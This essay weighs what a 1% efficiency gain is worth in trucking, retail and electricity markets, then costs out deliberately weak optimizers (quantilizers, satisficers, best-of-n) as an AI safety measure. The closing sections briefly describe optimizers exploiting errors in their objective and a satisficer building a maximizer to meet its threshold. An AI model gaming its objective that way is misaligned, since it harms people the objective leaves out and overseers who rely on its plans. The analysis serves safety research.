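Trucking also has good evidence on what better planning is worth. Carriers began installing on-board computers in trucks in the late 1980s. Hubbard measured the computers' effect in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, using US Census surveys of about 36,000 trucks in 1992 and 23,000 in 1997.

One kind of device, the trip recorder, stored data on speed, braking and stops, which a manager could read once the truck returned. It helped the company check on drivers and diagnose engine faults. The other, the electronic vehicle management system, did all of this and also sent the truck's position to the dispatcher, who could send messages back. Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution* explains that before such systems, dispatchers might turn down an order they could have filled, or send a distant truck when a closer one was free.

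Hubbard wanted to know whether the computers helped trucks to do more work while they were out on the road. A truck's yearly output is

loaded miles per year = loaded miles per shift × number of shifts

A company might put computers in the trucks it already used most, which would raise the second factor even if the computers had no effect. The survey recorded the weeks each truck worked but not its shifts, so Hubbard used the age of the trucks. Old trucks work fewer shifts, but he assumed they can haul as much per shift as new ones. By comparing how weeks and yearly loaded miles fell with age, he estimated that 10% more shifts went with about 4% more weeks, which let him remove the effect of extra shifts.

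In 1997, trucks with the advanced system drove 12.7% more loaded miles per shift than trucks without a computer. That is about 8,200 more loaded miles a year, or five fewer hours spent empty or idle in a 40-hour week. Trip recorders alone had no significant effect, so most of the gain came from better dispatching. The system cost about $100 a month per truck, less than 1% of operating costs.

Well-managed companies might have bought more computers and also filled their trucks better for other reasons. Hubbard's estimate barely changed when he controlled for the type of haul, the state and the product. But he could not identify the companies that owned the trucks, so differences in management may still account for part of his estimate.

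The gain took years to appear. Hubbard found no significant average effect for 1992, four or five years after the first devices went on sale. Dispatchers had to learn how to use the information, and the software had to improve, for instance by showing trucks on a map instead of in a list. A company that waited until others had worked this out may have lost very little.

The benefits were also uneven. For-hire carriers that hauled general freight long distances in ordinary enclosed trailers gained 23%. The equipped trucks in this group were 5.5% of the industry's trucks but produced 36% of the total gain. Trucks under longer contracts gained less because their regular schedules left dispatchers fewer decisions to improve.

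Even in the group that gained most, only about a third of trucks had the advanced system in 1997. The rest were still operating, although some competitors were getting far more work out of each shift. Hubbard's figure is an average for trucks whose owners chose to install the system, and the others might have gained less. But if they would have gained even a quarter as much, their disadvantage was well above 1%.

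Hubbard estimated that the computers raised truck use across the industry by 3.3%, worth about $16 billion a year. His data do not show how carriers and their customers divided this money. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, by Baker and Hubbard, found that for-hire carriers did win business from companies that ran their own trucks. The computers' dispatching features pushed hauls towards for-hire carriers, while the monitoring features pushed them towards companies' own fleets.

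Any carrier could lease the same device, and entry into truckload freight is easy, so customers probably received much of the saving through lower rates. Today's truckload margins are consistent with this, averaging 0.4% of revenue even though carriers have far better planning tools than they had in 1997.

### Carriers that shrink and carriers that close

In 2024 the average truckload carrier in ATRI's survey made a loss equal to 2.3% of its revenue. Carriers shrank, but the losses did not quickly put a large part of the segment out of business. In 2025 the carriers that ATRI surveyed cut their truck numbers by 2.4%, left another 10% of trucks without a driver and reduced other staff by 7.8%. This was their largest cut in capacity since the freight recession began in 2022.

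These figures exclude new entrants and carriers that closed before they could answer the survey. By October 2026, Lockridge was reporting that higher costs and tougher enforcement had removed enough capacity to change the outlook for the remaining carriers. A company that closes because of enforcement may have had low costs, so competition on efficiency doesn't explain all of the lost capacity.

Small operators can also delay closing by accepting less income. According to Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* (2026), carriers paid drivers who own their trucks an average of $2.08 a mile in 2025, the same as in the strong market of 2022, although costs had risen considerably. An owner-driver whose truck is paid for can keep working for some time on the equivalent of a poor wage, which keeps trucks on the road and rates low for everyone else.

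Rates recovered in 2026. Overdrive reports that its partner ATBS found that the average price for loads booked at short notice peaked at about $3.65 a mile in the second quarter. Excluding fuel, this was about $3.05, or 10 cents more than carriers needed to match their profits at the peak of the pandemic boom. Surviving carriers could make good money again, even some with slightly high costs.

At average truckload costs and margins, a hypothetical carrier with 20 trucks, each driven 80,000 miles a year, would have lost about $77,000 in 2024 and earned $14,000 in 2025. If its costs were 1% higher than average, it would be about $35,000 a year worse off. In 2024, market conditions would have cost it more than twice as much as its own inefficiency. But over three lean years the extra costs would add up to about $105,000, and a small company may not have that much in the bank.

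A 1% cost handicap may therefore have caused some truckload carriers to run out of money sooner, perhaps before rates recovered. This is an inference from the margins, since neither ATRI's survey nor Hubbard's data follow individual companies to closure. In less-than-truckload freight, the same handicap would have reduced the average margin from 11.6% to 10.7%, which would not have threatened survival.

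## Retail logistics and electricity generation: where the thin-margin account holds and where it fails

Large retailers also have thin profit margins, though most earn higher margins than truckload carriers. The figures below come from the companies' annual reports for fiscal years that ended in 2025.

| Company | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Operating margin | 1% of operating costs as a share of profit |
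|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 681.0 | 29.3 | 4.3% | 22% |
| Costco | 275.2 | 10.4 | 3.8% | 26% |
| Kroger | 147.1 | 3.8 | 2.6% | 37% |
| Target | 106.6 | 5.6 | 5.2% | 18% |

Logistics is only part of these costs, and it's hard to say how large a part because Kroger and Walmart include much of their transport spending in the cost of merchandise. Amazon reports more detail. In 2024 it spent $95.8 billion on shipping and $98.5 billion on fulfilment, which is mostly the cost of running warehouses. Together these came to about 39% of the costs of its two retail segments, which earned $28.8 billion on sales of $530 billion. Cutting both expenses by 1% would have raised that profit by nearly 7%.

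Logistics should make up a much smaller share of a supermarket's costs, because most customers carry their own groceries home. If that share were 5% at Kroger, cutting logistics costs by 1% would save about $72 million, or 1.9% of operating profit.

Companies' own reports of savings from better planning suggest similar amounts. Walmart announced in March 2024 that its route software had eliminated 30 million unnecessary miles. At the trucking industry's average cost of $2.336 a mile, those miles would have cost $70 million, or 0.24% of Walmart's operating profit. Amazon announced in July 2025 that a new AI model, DeepFleet, would cut the travel time of its one million warehouse robots by 10%. It gave no dollar value, but if robot travel accounted for 5% of fulfilment costs and the cost of that travel also fell by 10%, Amazon would save about $490 million a year, or 1.7% of its retail profit.

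### Walmart's dense store network

A retailer can also shorten its routes by building stores close together, and rivals can't copy that by buying software. Walmart opened its first store in 1962 near Bentonville, Arkansas, and from then on almost always added stores next to areas it already served. Over 80% of what it sells passes through its own distribution centers.

Holmes (2011), in *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density*, estimated how much Walmart gained by opening stores close to one another. Walmart keeps its logistics costs secret, so he estimated the sales it gave up when new stores took customers from existing ones nearby, and used those lost sales to infer the gain.

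Holmes compared Walmart's actual sequence of store openings with many alternatives and estimated that the company saves about $3,500 a year for each mile closer a store is to its distribution center. Suppose Walmart can open its next store in a nearby town or in one 100 miles farther from a distribution center. The nearby store would take so many customers from other Walmarts that the company would earn $300,000 a year less, before distribution costs. If Walmart chooses the nearby town anyway, being 100 miles closer must be worth at least $300,000 a year to it, or $3,000 a mile. When Walmart chooses the farther town instead, the extra earnings from that choice give an upper limit on what the shorter distance is worth.

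Trucking explains only part of that. With one delivery a day, each mile of distance adds 730 truck-miles a year, which costs about $1,700 even at 2025 prices. Much of the rest probably comes from fast restocking. Holmes mentions that Walmart refilled its shelves with American flags on the day of the September 11 attacks.

For a store with sales of $70 million, being 100 miles farther from its distribution center would cost $350,000, or 0.5% of sales. At a margin of 4%, that is an eighth of the store's profit. A supercenter also sells groceries, so it needs a food distribution center as well and can incur this cost twice.

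The method assumes that Walmart chose its locations well, so it can't be used to judge Walmart's planners. It also leaves out how competitors responded. Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, modelled Walmart and Kmart choosing locations against each other, and found that scale economies were important for Walmart but less so for Kmart. Kmart was a large chain too, so size alone did not produce the advantage. Jia also attributed up to half of the net change in the number of small discount stores to Walmart's expansion.

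This kind of cost difference does drive out competitors. It lasted for decades because a rival would have had to move its stores and warehouses to match it. A better route planner would have helped Kmart only with the routes its existing stores allowed.

### Money that retailers leave in their prices

Retailers that work hard to cut distribution costs can be careless about prices. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although their customers and local competitors vary widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gives up about $16 million of profit a year.

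The main data cover 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores. Within a chain, prices were only about 0.5% higher where local income per person was $10,000 higher. Between chains, prices were about 4% higher where average income was $10,000 higher. So chains adjust their overall prices to their customers' average income but hardly adjust them to local income from store to store.

The cost of this depends on how sensitive shoppers are to price. In a simple model where a 1% price rise always cuts sales by e percent, the most profitable price is

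price = marginal cost × e / (e − 1)

At a typical chain, the price elasticity of demand, e, was about 2.81 in stores with very price-sensitive shoppers and 2.22 in stores with less sensitive ones. The most profitable prices are then 1.55 and 1.82 times marginal cost, so the second group of stores should charge 17% more. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found an actual difference of 0.4%.

"Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains" estimates that flexible prices would raise the median chain's profit by 1.6% of revenue. At Kroger's operating margin of 2.6%, a gain of that size would increase operating profit by more than half.

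The exact figure is doubtful, though. Kroger's merchandise costs take up roughly 77% of its sales, which means a markup of about 30%, far below the 55% and 82% in the model. Shoppers may also respond more strongly to a lasting price difference than to a weekly one, because they have time to find another store. DellaVigna and Gentzkow checked this with 114 stores that changed owners. Prices in these stores quickly moved to the new chain's levels, and the long-run responses were highly correlated with the weekly estimates, but the two could still differ in size. The estimate of the loss has also changed. NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), which described an earlier version of the work, put it at 7 to 9% of profits. In the later model, the loss is 1.6% of revenue, which is only about 4% of profit before overheads.

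Even a quarter of the estimated gain from varying prices between stores would be worth more to most grocers than a 1% improvement in logistics. Managers and consultants in the industry gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow two main reasons why chains keep uniform prices. One is inertia, since changing the system takes effort and the managers who would have to do it may gain little. The other is the chain's image, since customers who discover that another branch is cheaper may feel cheated and shop elsewhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more. If they are wrong, uniform pricing may be a sensible policy that looks like a mistake only because the model leaves out customers' resentment.

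A chain may struggle to measure price sensitivity accurately enough in each store. It can also avoid local price wars by committing to one national price.

Competition puts little pressure on a chain to abandon uniform prices across its stores, because most of its rivals price the same way. A rival that adopted flexible prices would earn more, but partly by charging more in some stores, which hardly threatens nearby chains. Uniform pricing is also not universal. Kim and Navarrete (2026) show in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* that the degree of uniformity varies between products even within the same food category.

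### Company margins and the last plant's spread

Company accounts show margins well above the few percent that people often attribute to electricity generation. Duke Energy, a mostly regulated American utility, had an operating profit of $7.9 billion on revenue of $30.4 billion in 2024, a margin of 26%. This includes its power lines as well as its plants. The NYU Stern figures for general utilities are similar, with an after-tax operating margin of about 20%.

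Merchant generators, which sell at market prices without a regulated return, have less stable profits. Vistra, one of the largest in the United States, made a net profit of $2.8 billion on revenue of $17.2 billion in 2024, a net margin of 16%, but lost more than $1.2 billion in each of 2021 and 2022. "A few percent" therefore does not describe its margin well. Vistra also sells electricity to households, and changes in the value of its hedges affect its results, so its margin in any one year is a poor measure of how efficiently its plants run.

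The claim makes more sense for a single plant in a single hour. In many wholesale markets, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last plant needed sets the price paid to all of them. Suppose a gas plant burns 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity. With gas at $4 per MMBtu, fuel costs $28 per megawatt-hour, and other running costs bring the total to $30. If a more expensive plant sets the price at $30.50, the gas plant's spread, the price minus its running cost, is 50 cents, or 1.6% of the price.

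If the plant burns 1% less gas, it saves 28 cents per megawatt-hour and its spread rises to 78 cents, an increase of 56%. Over 2,000 such hours at 500 megawatts, its earnings above running costs would rise from $500,000 to $780,000. It might also run for more hours, because a 28-cent cost reduction could move it ahead of several similar plants in the queue.

In the same hour, a nuclear plant with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour earns $15.50 above those costs. If every gas plant becomes 1% more efficient, the price falls by about 28 cents. The gas plant's spread then returns to roughly 50 cents, and the nuclear plant earns 28 cents less although nothing about it has changed.

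A plant with a small spread in ordinary hours isn't necessarily close to bankruptcy. Plants that are called on last earn much of their money in a few hours of very high prices, and in some markets they are also paid for being available. They need that income to cover the cost of construction. Using 1% more fuel can take most of the profit from an ordinary hour but make almost no difference when the price is $500 per megawatt-hour.

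### Utilities whose customers pay the costs

Many generators face no such market. A regulator sets their prices so that revenue covers their costs and gives investors a return:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

Suppose a utility has $10 billion of capital and an allowed return of 7%, so its investors are due $700 million. It also spends $1 billion on fuel. If poor planning makes it burn 1% more, its fuel bill rises by $10 million. Where the regulator lets the utility pass fuel costs on to customers, they pay the extra $10 million and investors are still due $700 million. A merchant generator would have to absorb the extra cost itself. The regulated utility also can't lose its customers to a competitor that plans better.

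Regulators can put pressure on costs by refusing to let a utility recover wasteful spending. They also usually leave prices unchanged between reviews, so the utility keeps what it saves on items such as maintenance until the next review. But this pressure depends on regulators noticing the waste, and a 1% planning loss is easy to miss in a fuel bill that changes with the weather.

### Who gains from a near-optimal schedule

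In many American electricity markets, an independent grid operator decides which plants run the next day. Generators owned by different companies submit their costs and technical limits, and the operator solves the unit commitment problem for the whole region. Because it has only a few hours, it stops at a near-optimal schedule. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, point out that stopping there would only raise costs slightly for a traditional monopoly utility, but when many companies own the plants, it also changes which of them make money.

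Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, measured how much the scheduling method affects cost, using one day's offers from 276 generating units in New England. In a simplified model, the cheapest schedule cost $8.07 million. They then tried Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that most operators had used until shortly before. It sets trial prices for electricity, lets each unit respond separately, adjusts the prices and then repairs the schedule so that supply meets demand. By varying how fast the prices adjusted, they produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the cheapest one.

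In five of the eleven schedules, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus than they would have under the cheapest schedule. A unit's surplus is its revenue minus the costs stated in its offer.

| Gap | Extra cost | Units affected | Average change per unit | Average change with make-whole payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | $43,000 | 112 | $1,374 | $973 |
| 0.64% | $52,000 | 109 | $1,404 | $973 |
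| 1.21% | $97,000 | 141 | $1,806 | $1,225 |
| 1.33% | $108,000 | 125 | $1,606 | $972 |
| 1.82% | $147,000 | 128 | $1,605 | $845 |

A make-whole payment makes up the difference when a unit's revenue for the day is less than its stated costs. Suppose the gas plant described above runs for ten hours at 500 megawatts with a spread of 50 cents. It earns $2,500, but starting it up cost $20,000, so the operator pays it the missing $17,500. These payments reduce the differences between schedules, since a unit that would only break even loses nothing when the operator leaves it off. They also weaken the reward for efficiency. If the plant burns 1% less gas and lowers its offer to match, it earns $3,900 from the spread and receives $16,100 from the operator, so its surplus is still zero.

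Even with these payments, the schedule with the largest gap had the smallest average change in surplus, partly because a different schedule can change the price for everyone. In all eleven schedules, the price in one evening hour was more than $45 per megawatt-hour too high. Total payments to generators averaged $360,000 more than under the optimal schedule, while production costs averaged $102,000 more. Generators as a group were therefore better off with the worse schedules, at customers' expense.

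Sioshansi and colleagues also tested branch and bound, the newer method, which proves a bound on the optimum as it searches. In the simplified model, it passed through five imperfect schedules on the way to the optimum, and with make-whole payments no unit's surplus changed by more than 2 cents per megawatt-hour. In a fuller model of the New England market, closing a large gap reduced the changes in surplus, but below about 0.3% a smaller gap did not reliably mean smaller changes. Schedules with gaps above 0.3% changed surpluses by averages of 44 to 76 cents per megawatt-hour. The average change was 4 cents for a schedule with a gap of 0.13%, but 26 cents for one with a gap of 0.001%.

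Sioshansi and Tignor simulated a year in New England with four different stopping rules and found that these daily gains and losses did not cancel out. One generator's annual surplus was $8.1 million under the optimal schedules and $13.9 million when the solver stopped at a gap of 0.01%. Another lost $234,000 in a single day while producing almost the same amount of electricity, because the price in one hour was $60 instead of $502. Flexible plants that mostly serve peak demand had the least predictable surpluses. About 105 of the 276 generators ran no differently. The simulation reused offers from one February day all year, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure any real company's losses.

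Computers have improved since then, but operators still stop early. According to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), they often accept gaps of 0.1% or 0.001%, and which near-optimal schedule they get is random.

A generator in such a market can lose more from the operator's choice of schedule than from its own inefficiency, and it cannot avoid that loss by running its plant better. Profit is therefore an unreliable guide to which plants should stay in business. The operator has no competitor with a better solver, so a suboptimal schedule will not put it out of business.

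### Pricing rules that limit the redistribution

Much of this instability comes from how operators calculate prices. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, give an example with fifteen plants of up to 25 megawatts each. Five can produce any amount at $10 per megawatt-hour. Another five cost $15 but must run at full output or not at all. The last five cost $25 and can produce any amount. Demand is slightly more than 225 megawatts.

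The cheapest schedule uses all five $10 plants, four of the five $15 plants and a small amount of output from a $25 plant. Under the standard rule, the operator takes the set of running plants as given and sets the price at the cost of one more unit of output from them, which is $25. Each $15 plant that runs earns $250 an hour, and the one left out earns nothing. The total cost is the same whichever $15 plant is left out, so the operator's arbitrary choice determines which four earn the $250.

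Under the alternative, the operator keeps the same schedule but calculates prices separately, as if any plant could be partly on. The fifth $15 plant could then supply the sliver of demand, so the price is $15. The $15 plants make no profit whether or not they run, and the $25 plant receives a small make-whole payment.

Eldridge and colleagues prove that when the price does not depend on which schedule the operator picks,

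redistribution ≤ 2 × (extra cost of the schedule) + 4 × (duality gap)

Redistribution here means the sum of the absolute changes in generators' profits and customers' gains. The duality gap measures how far the prices fall short of making the cheapest schedule the most profitable one for every plant. If a schedule costs $10,000 more than the cheapest one and the duality gap is $5,000, the redistribution is at most $40,000.

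They tested the idea on models of PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, with about 1,000 generators. Under the standard rule, the average redistribution was 0.80% of system cost. It fell to 0.01% under their "tight" version of the alternative, which relaxes each plant's on/off choice while describing its limits as precisely as possible. On a smaller test system with 96 generators, it fell from 10.1% to 0.12%. A partial version that lets only the scheduled plants be partly on raised redistribution on the smaller system to 25.1%.

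A market needs more from its prices than stable payments. Under the alternative rule, some owners can have a reason to run plants when the operator has told them not to, or the reverse, and economists have not agreed on which rule is best overall. The alternative rule may still reduce gaming. In the fifteen-plant example, the standard rule gives owners a reason to distort their offers, which raises the expected cost of the schedule by 1.4%.

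Owners can also schedule their own plants instead of leaving the decision to the operator. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, report that such plants account for about 41% of offers in PJM's day-ahead market. Some owners may do this for strategic reasons, and others because the operator's software does not represent their plants properly.

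### Texas generators that barely bid

Generators can also lose money through poor decisions, and in Texas many did so for more than a year. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied the state's balancing market from September 2001 to January 2003. Companies sold most of their electricity under contracts, and the balancing market covered last-minute differences between supply and demand, which came to 2 to 5% of all energy.

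Each company submitted offers to raise or lower its output at different prices. Hortaçsu and Puller used the plants' running costs and the other companies' bids to calculate each company's most profitable offers. They then measured each company's actual gain over not bidding as a share of the gain those offers would have earned.

| Company | Available profit, $ per hour | Profit captured, $ per hour | Share captured |
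|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 3,422 | 79% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 820 | 37% |
| City of Austin | 1,907 | 581 | 30% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2,380 | 140 | 6% |

Of the 35 companies, 22 captured less than 20%. Most of them asked for too much. On one day in May 2002, Guadalupe's marginal cost was $28 per megawatt-hour whether it raised or lowered its output, but it offered to produce more only at $33 or above and to produce less only at $11 or below. At a price of $30, it missed a profit of $2 per megawatt-hour by not producing more. At $20, it could have saved $8 per megawatt-hour by cutting its output and buying the electricity it owed its customers.

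The companies could have done better without perfect foresight. Hortaçsu and Puller tried a simple rule that assumed rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier, which traders could work out from public data. Bidding this way would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best possible bids.

Bidding well costs money, however. One market participant estimated that a basic trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Guadalupe was missing out on about $2,240 an hour in the early-evening period that Hortaçsu and Puller studied. It would have needed roughly 450 such hours a year to cover the running costs alone, so a desk might well have paid off. The city of Denton's utility was missing out on $20 an hour, too little to justify a desk. Among companies that did their own bidding, those with more at stake generally did better.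 Smaller ones improved slowly, by about 10 percentage points a year.

The companies lost a smaller share of their total profits because they sold most of their electricity under contracts. Even so, they captured at most 80% of their total potential profit on average. This upper limit assumes they made as much as possible from their contract sales, because Hortaçsu and Puller could not see the contract prices.

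Poor bidding also raised production costs in the balancing market, which were 27% higher than necessary. About four fifths of the waste came from companies that bid too steeply to take part, and the rest came from large companies that used their market power skilfully. This calculation relies on 62 of the 220 periods in the sample, mostly from the market's first six months, when companies were still learning. In a later study of Texas, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) found that larger companies and those with better-educated managers bid more skilfully. A merger that puts a weak bidder's plants under a more skilful company can therefore make production cheaper, even though it leaves fewer competitors.

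## What deliberately weak optimization costs

A company that installs a deliberately weak optimizer gives up some savings to try to limit harm that its objective doesn't account for, whereas Guadalupe and the other Texas generators that bid poorly did not do so as a safety measure. How much the company gives up depends on the design, how strict the setting is and how good its human planners already are.

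### Exact definitions

A satisficer accepts any plan that costs no more than a threshold T. If T is 3% above the lowest possible cost, the optimality gap cannot exceed 3%, but nothing limits unmodelled harm. The threshold also has to be updated, because a limit of $25 million that was easy to meet last year may be impossible to meet after fuel prices rise.

D(a) is the probability that the trusted distribution, here the dispatchers' plans, produces plan a. A q-quantilizer ranks the plans from cheapest to most expensive, keeps the cheapest ones until their probabilities add up to q, and picks among those in proportion to D(a). Every plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, except a plan that straddles the cut-off, which gets only the remaining probability.

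Suppose dispatchers choose plan A, the cheapest, 5% of the time, plan B 10% of the time, and plan C, the most expensive, 85% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer picks A half the time, B half the time and C never. With q = 1, it picks each plan as often as the dispatchers do, and as q approaches zero, it always picks the cheapest plan they ever produce.

A satisficer that draws human plans at random until one meets its threshold is a quantilizer, with q equal to the fraction of human plans that pass. Satisficing becomes dangerous when the search goes outside the distribution of human plans. In MIRI's extreme case, a satisficer builds a maximizer because that is an effective way to meet its threshold. A quantilizer avoids this if building a maximizer is very improbable under its trusted distribution.

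### Why the harm has a limit

Let H(a) be the unmodelled harm of plan a, and suppose it is never negative. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. By construction, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every plan. Then

expected harm = sum of Q(a) × H(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × H(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

So choosing from the best 10% does at most ten times the average harm of the trusted plans, and choosing from the best 1% does at most a hundred times. The harm reaches that limit only if all the harmful plans are among those the quantilizer keeps. If harm is unrelated to cost, the quantilizer does no more harm on average than the dispatchers. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee scores better on the objective, since a quantilizer puts as much probability on the cheapest plans as the cap allows.

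The proof fails if harm can be negative, meaning that some plans do good the objective doesn't count. Suppose half the dispatchers' plans leave drivers time to help customers, which creates $100 of goodwill, and the other half rush the drivers and do $100 of harm. The average harm is zero, so the bound on the quantilizer's expected harm would also be zero. But the rushed plans are cheaper, so a 0.5-quantilizer picks only those and does $100 of harm.

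Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of the bound for this case. If the trusted plans do average net harm k, and no plan's uncounted benefit exceeds c, then

expected harm ≤ (k + (1 − q) × c) / q

With k = 0, c = $100 and q = 0.5, the limit is $100, which equals the harm in the example. If the uncounted benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing guarantees nothing, and only copying the trusted distribution is safe.

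Under the bound, choosing from the best 1% of trusted plans could also multiply their existing risk by 100, raising a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to one in ten thousand.

Repetition is a more practical problem for a company that plans its routes every day. MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each day's harm depends only on that day's plan, the total is still at most 1/q times the human total. But some harm builds up, as when a driver gets five exhausting routes in a row. If human plans vary independently from day today, five consecutive plans from the best tenth occur once in 100,000 weeks. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning produces such a week every week. The company could restore the bound by choosing whole weeks from the best tenth of human weeks. This would save less, because good and bad days partly cancel out within a week, so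 the best weeks are less exceptional than the best days.

### A stylized company

Suppose a company has $1 billion of revenue and, when it uses the cheapest possible plans, an operating margin of 4.1%, which is what IATA expects for airlines this year. Its planner controls 30% of its costs, or $288 million. Human plans cost an average of 5% more than the cheapest plan, and this excess is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

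The lowest tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest hundredth averages 2.665 below. Choosing from the best 10% therefore leaves an average gap of 5 − 1.5 × 1.755, or about 2.4%, and choosing from the best 1% leaves about 1.0%. The leverage formula converts these gaps into shares of profit.

| Rule | Average gap | Limit on harm, relative to human plans | Yearly cost, $ million | Share of operating profit |
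|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy human plans | 5.0% | 1 times | 14.4 | 35% |
| Choose from the best half | 3.8% | 2 times | 10.9 | 27% |
| Choose from the best 10% | 2.4% | 10 times | 6.8 | 16.6% |
| Choose from the best 1% | 1.0% | 100 times | 2.9 | 7.0% |
| Always take the cheapest plan | 0% | none | 0 | 0% |

The table stops at 1% because the normal curve can't be accurate much further out. It puts about four plans in 10,000 below the lowest possible cost.

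An owner could also use these figures to choose q. Moving from copying humans to the best 10% saves $7.6 million a year and adds, at worst, nine times the harm of human plans. Even an owner who assumes the worst should therefore make that move if human plans do less than about $840,000 of unmodelled harm a year. Going on to the best 1% saves another $3.9 million but could add 90 times the harm of human plans, so the same owner should do it only if human plans do less than about $44,000 of harm a year. Nobody has measured this harm, but a company might be able to estimate its rough size from complaints, accidents and staff turnover.

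If the days are independent, choosing whole weeks from the best 10%, to guard against harm that builds up, would leave a gap of 3.8%. That would reduce profit by 27%, as much as choosing from the best half each day.

The company may not know the full distribution of human plans. It can instead generate n plans of the kind its dispatchers make and keep the cheapest, a method called best-of-n. The chance that a plan is among the n draws, and so can be chosen, is at most n times D(a), so the limit on harm is n times the human average. The average gap is 2.7% with ten draws, slightly worse than the quantilizer's 2.4% for the same limit, and 1.2% with a hundred draws.

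Best-of-n becomes less safe as the number of draws increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how often the base distribution produces that exploit and on the number of draws. If one plan in 10,000 exploits an error in the objective, the chance of drawing at least one such plan is about 0.1% with ten draws and 63% with 10,000.

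All of this assumes that a machine can produce plans the way a dispatcher would. That is much harder for more general AI systems, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Better and worse human planners

The cost of weak optimization depends heavily on the average and spread of the human plans. Everything else in the example stays the same in the table.

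| Human plans: average gap and standard deviation | Gap, best 10% | Share of profit | Gap, best 1% | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.3 points | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 5% and 1.5 points | 2.4% | 16.6% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 20% and 6 points | 9.5% | 66% | 4.0% | 28% |
| 20% and 1.5 points | 17.4% | 122% | 16.0% | 112% |

Caution costs the company little when human plans are already close to the best possible. It can cost a lot when they are far from it, especially when the plans are also much alike, as in the last row. If every dispatcher follows the same bad habit, even their best plan includes it, and a quantilizer can't discover a better method that none of them has tried. The company would then do better to improve the trusted distribution than to make q smaller, for instance by having people check and approve some of an optimizer's plans.

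Evidence on how close real planners come to the best route is patchy. *Vaximap* (Kirk, Barker and colleagues, 2022) examines a free route planner that British doctors' surgeries used to vaccinate housebound patients against Covid. In its model of human performance, hand-planned routes with up to 25 stops are less than 5% longer than the shortest route, so the 5% in the example is reasonable for small routes. People could easily do worse on a harder problem, with hundreds of vehicles and legal limits on working hours.

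Two rules at the same company can also differ in efficiency. *Tuning Dispatch Thresholds for Fixed Last-Mile Routes* (2026) examined an operator's rules for when to send out its trucks. One rule was efficient, since no alternative tested was both cheaper and at least as fast. The other wasted about 5.0% of cost at the same delivery time.

The gaps are larger for long-term investment. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites a historical comparison in which Britain's actual system cost 9 to 24% more than the cost-optimal one. Much of that gap may come from aims other than cost or from wrong forecasts, so better software would not have recovered all of it.

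### Gains over current practice

The comparison so far has been with a perfect optimizer, which many companies don't have. If the company in the example currently uses human plans, it earns $26.6 million, a margin of about 2.7%. Choosing from the best 10% of those plans would raise its profit by 28%, and choosing from the best 1% would raise it by 43%. A manager who compares this year's accounts with last year's would see a profitable investment, even though the planner is designed to give up some profit.

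A weak optimizer also saves planning time. Kirk and colleagues estimated that better routes saved 880 hours of travel, while automating the planning saved 4,834 hours of looking up addresses and arranging stops. A planner that deliberately chose slightly longer routes would still have saved nearly all of those 4,834 hours.

*Practice-Based Optimization for the Strategic Locomotive Assignment Problem* (2025) measured what a railway gains from small departures from its existing plan. Compared with a model that only rearranged the existing work at terminals, allowing one extra unit of capacity cut cost by 1.5% and allowing two cut it by 2.8%. Each further unit gained less. A 1% cut was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a week. The result suggests that a planner can stay close to familiar practice and still find much of the available saving, although the model wasn't a quantilizer, because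 it optimized fully within those limits.

Part of the saving can pay for things the objective omits. *Real-World, Large Scale, Multi-Period Log Truck Routing and Scheduling* (2026) compared optimized plans with the ones that an industrial partner in Canadian forestry had carried out. The researchers and the partner agreed that some of the savings could go into higher rates for trucking contractors, partly so that the contractors would cooperate with the new tool.

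### Leike's three taxes

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost or lost performance that comes with making a system safer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divides this tax into lost performance, development cost and delay.

For the company in the example, the performance tax is the optimality gap, which is $2.9 million a year for a planner that chooses from the best 1%. The development tax is the cost of collecting human plans and building a model of them, a mostly one-off expense that a large company can spread over more routes. If the planner saves $11.5 million a year over human plans, each month of delay for extra testing costs the company almost $1 million in lost savings.

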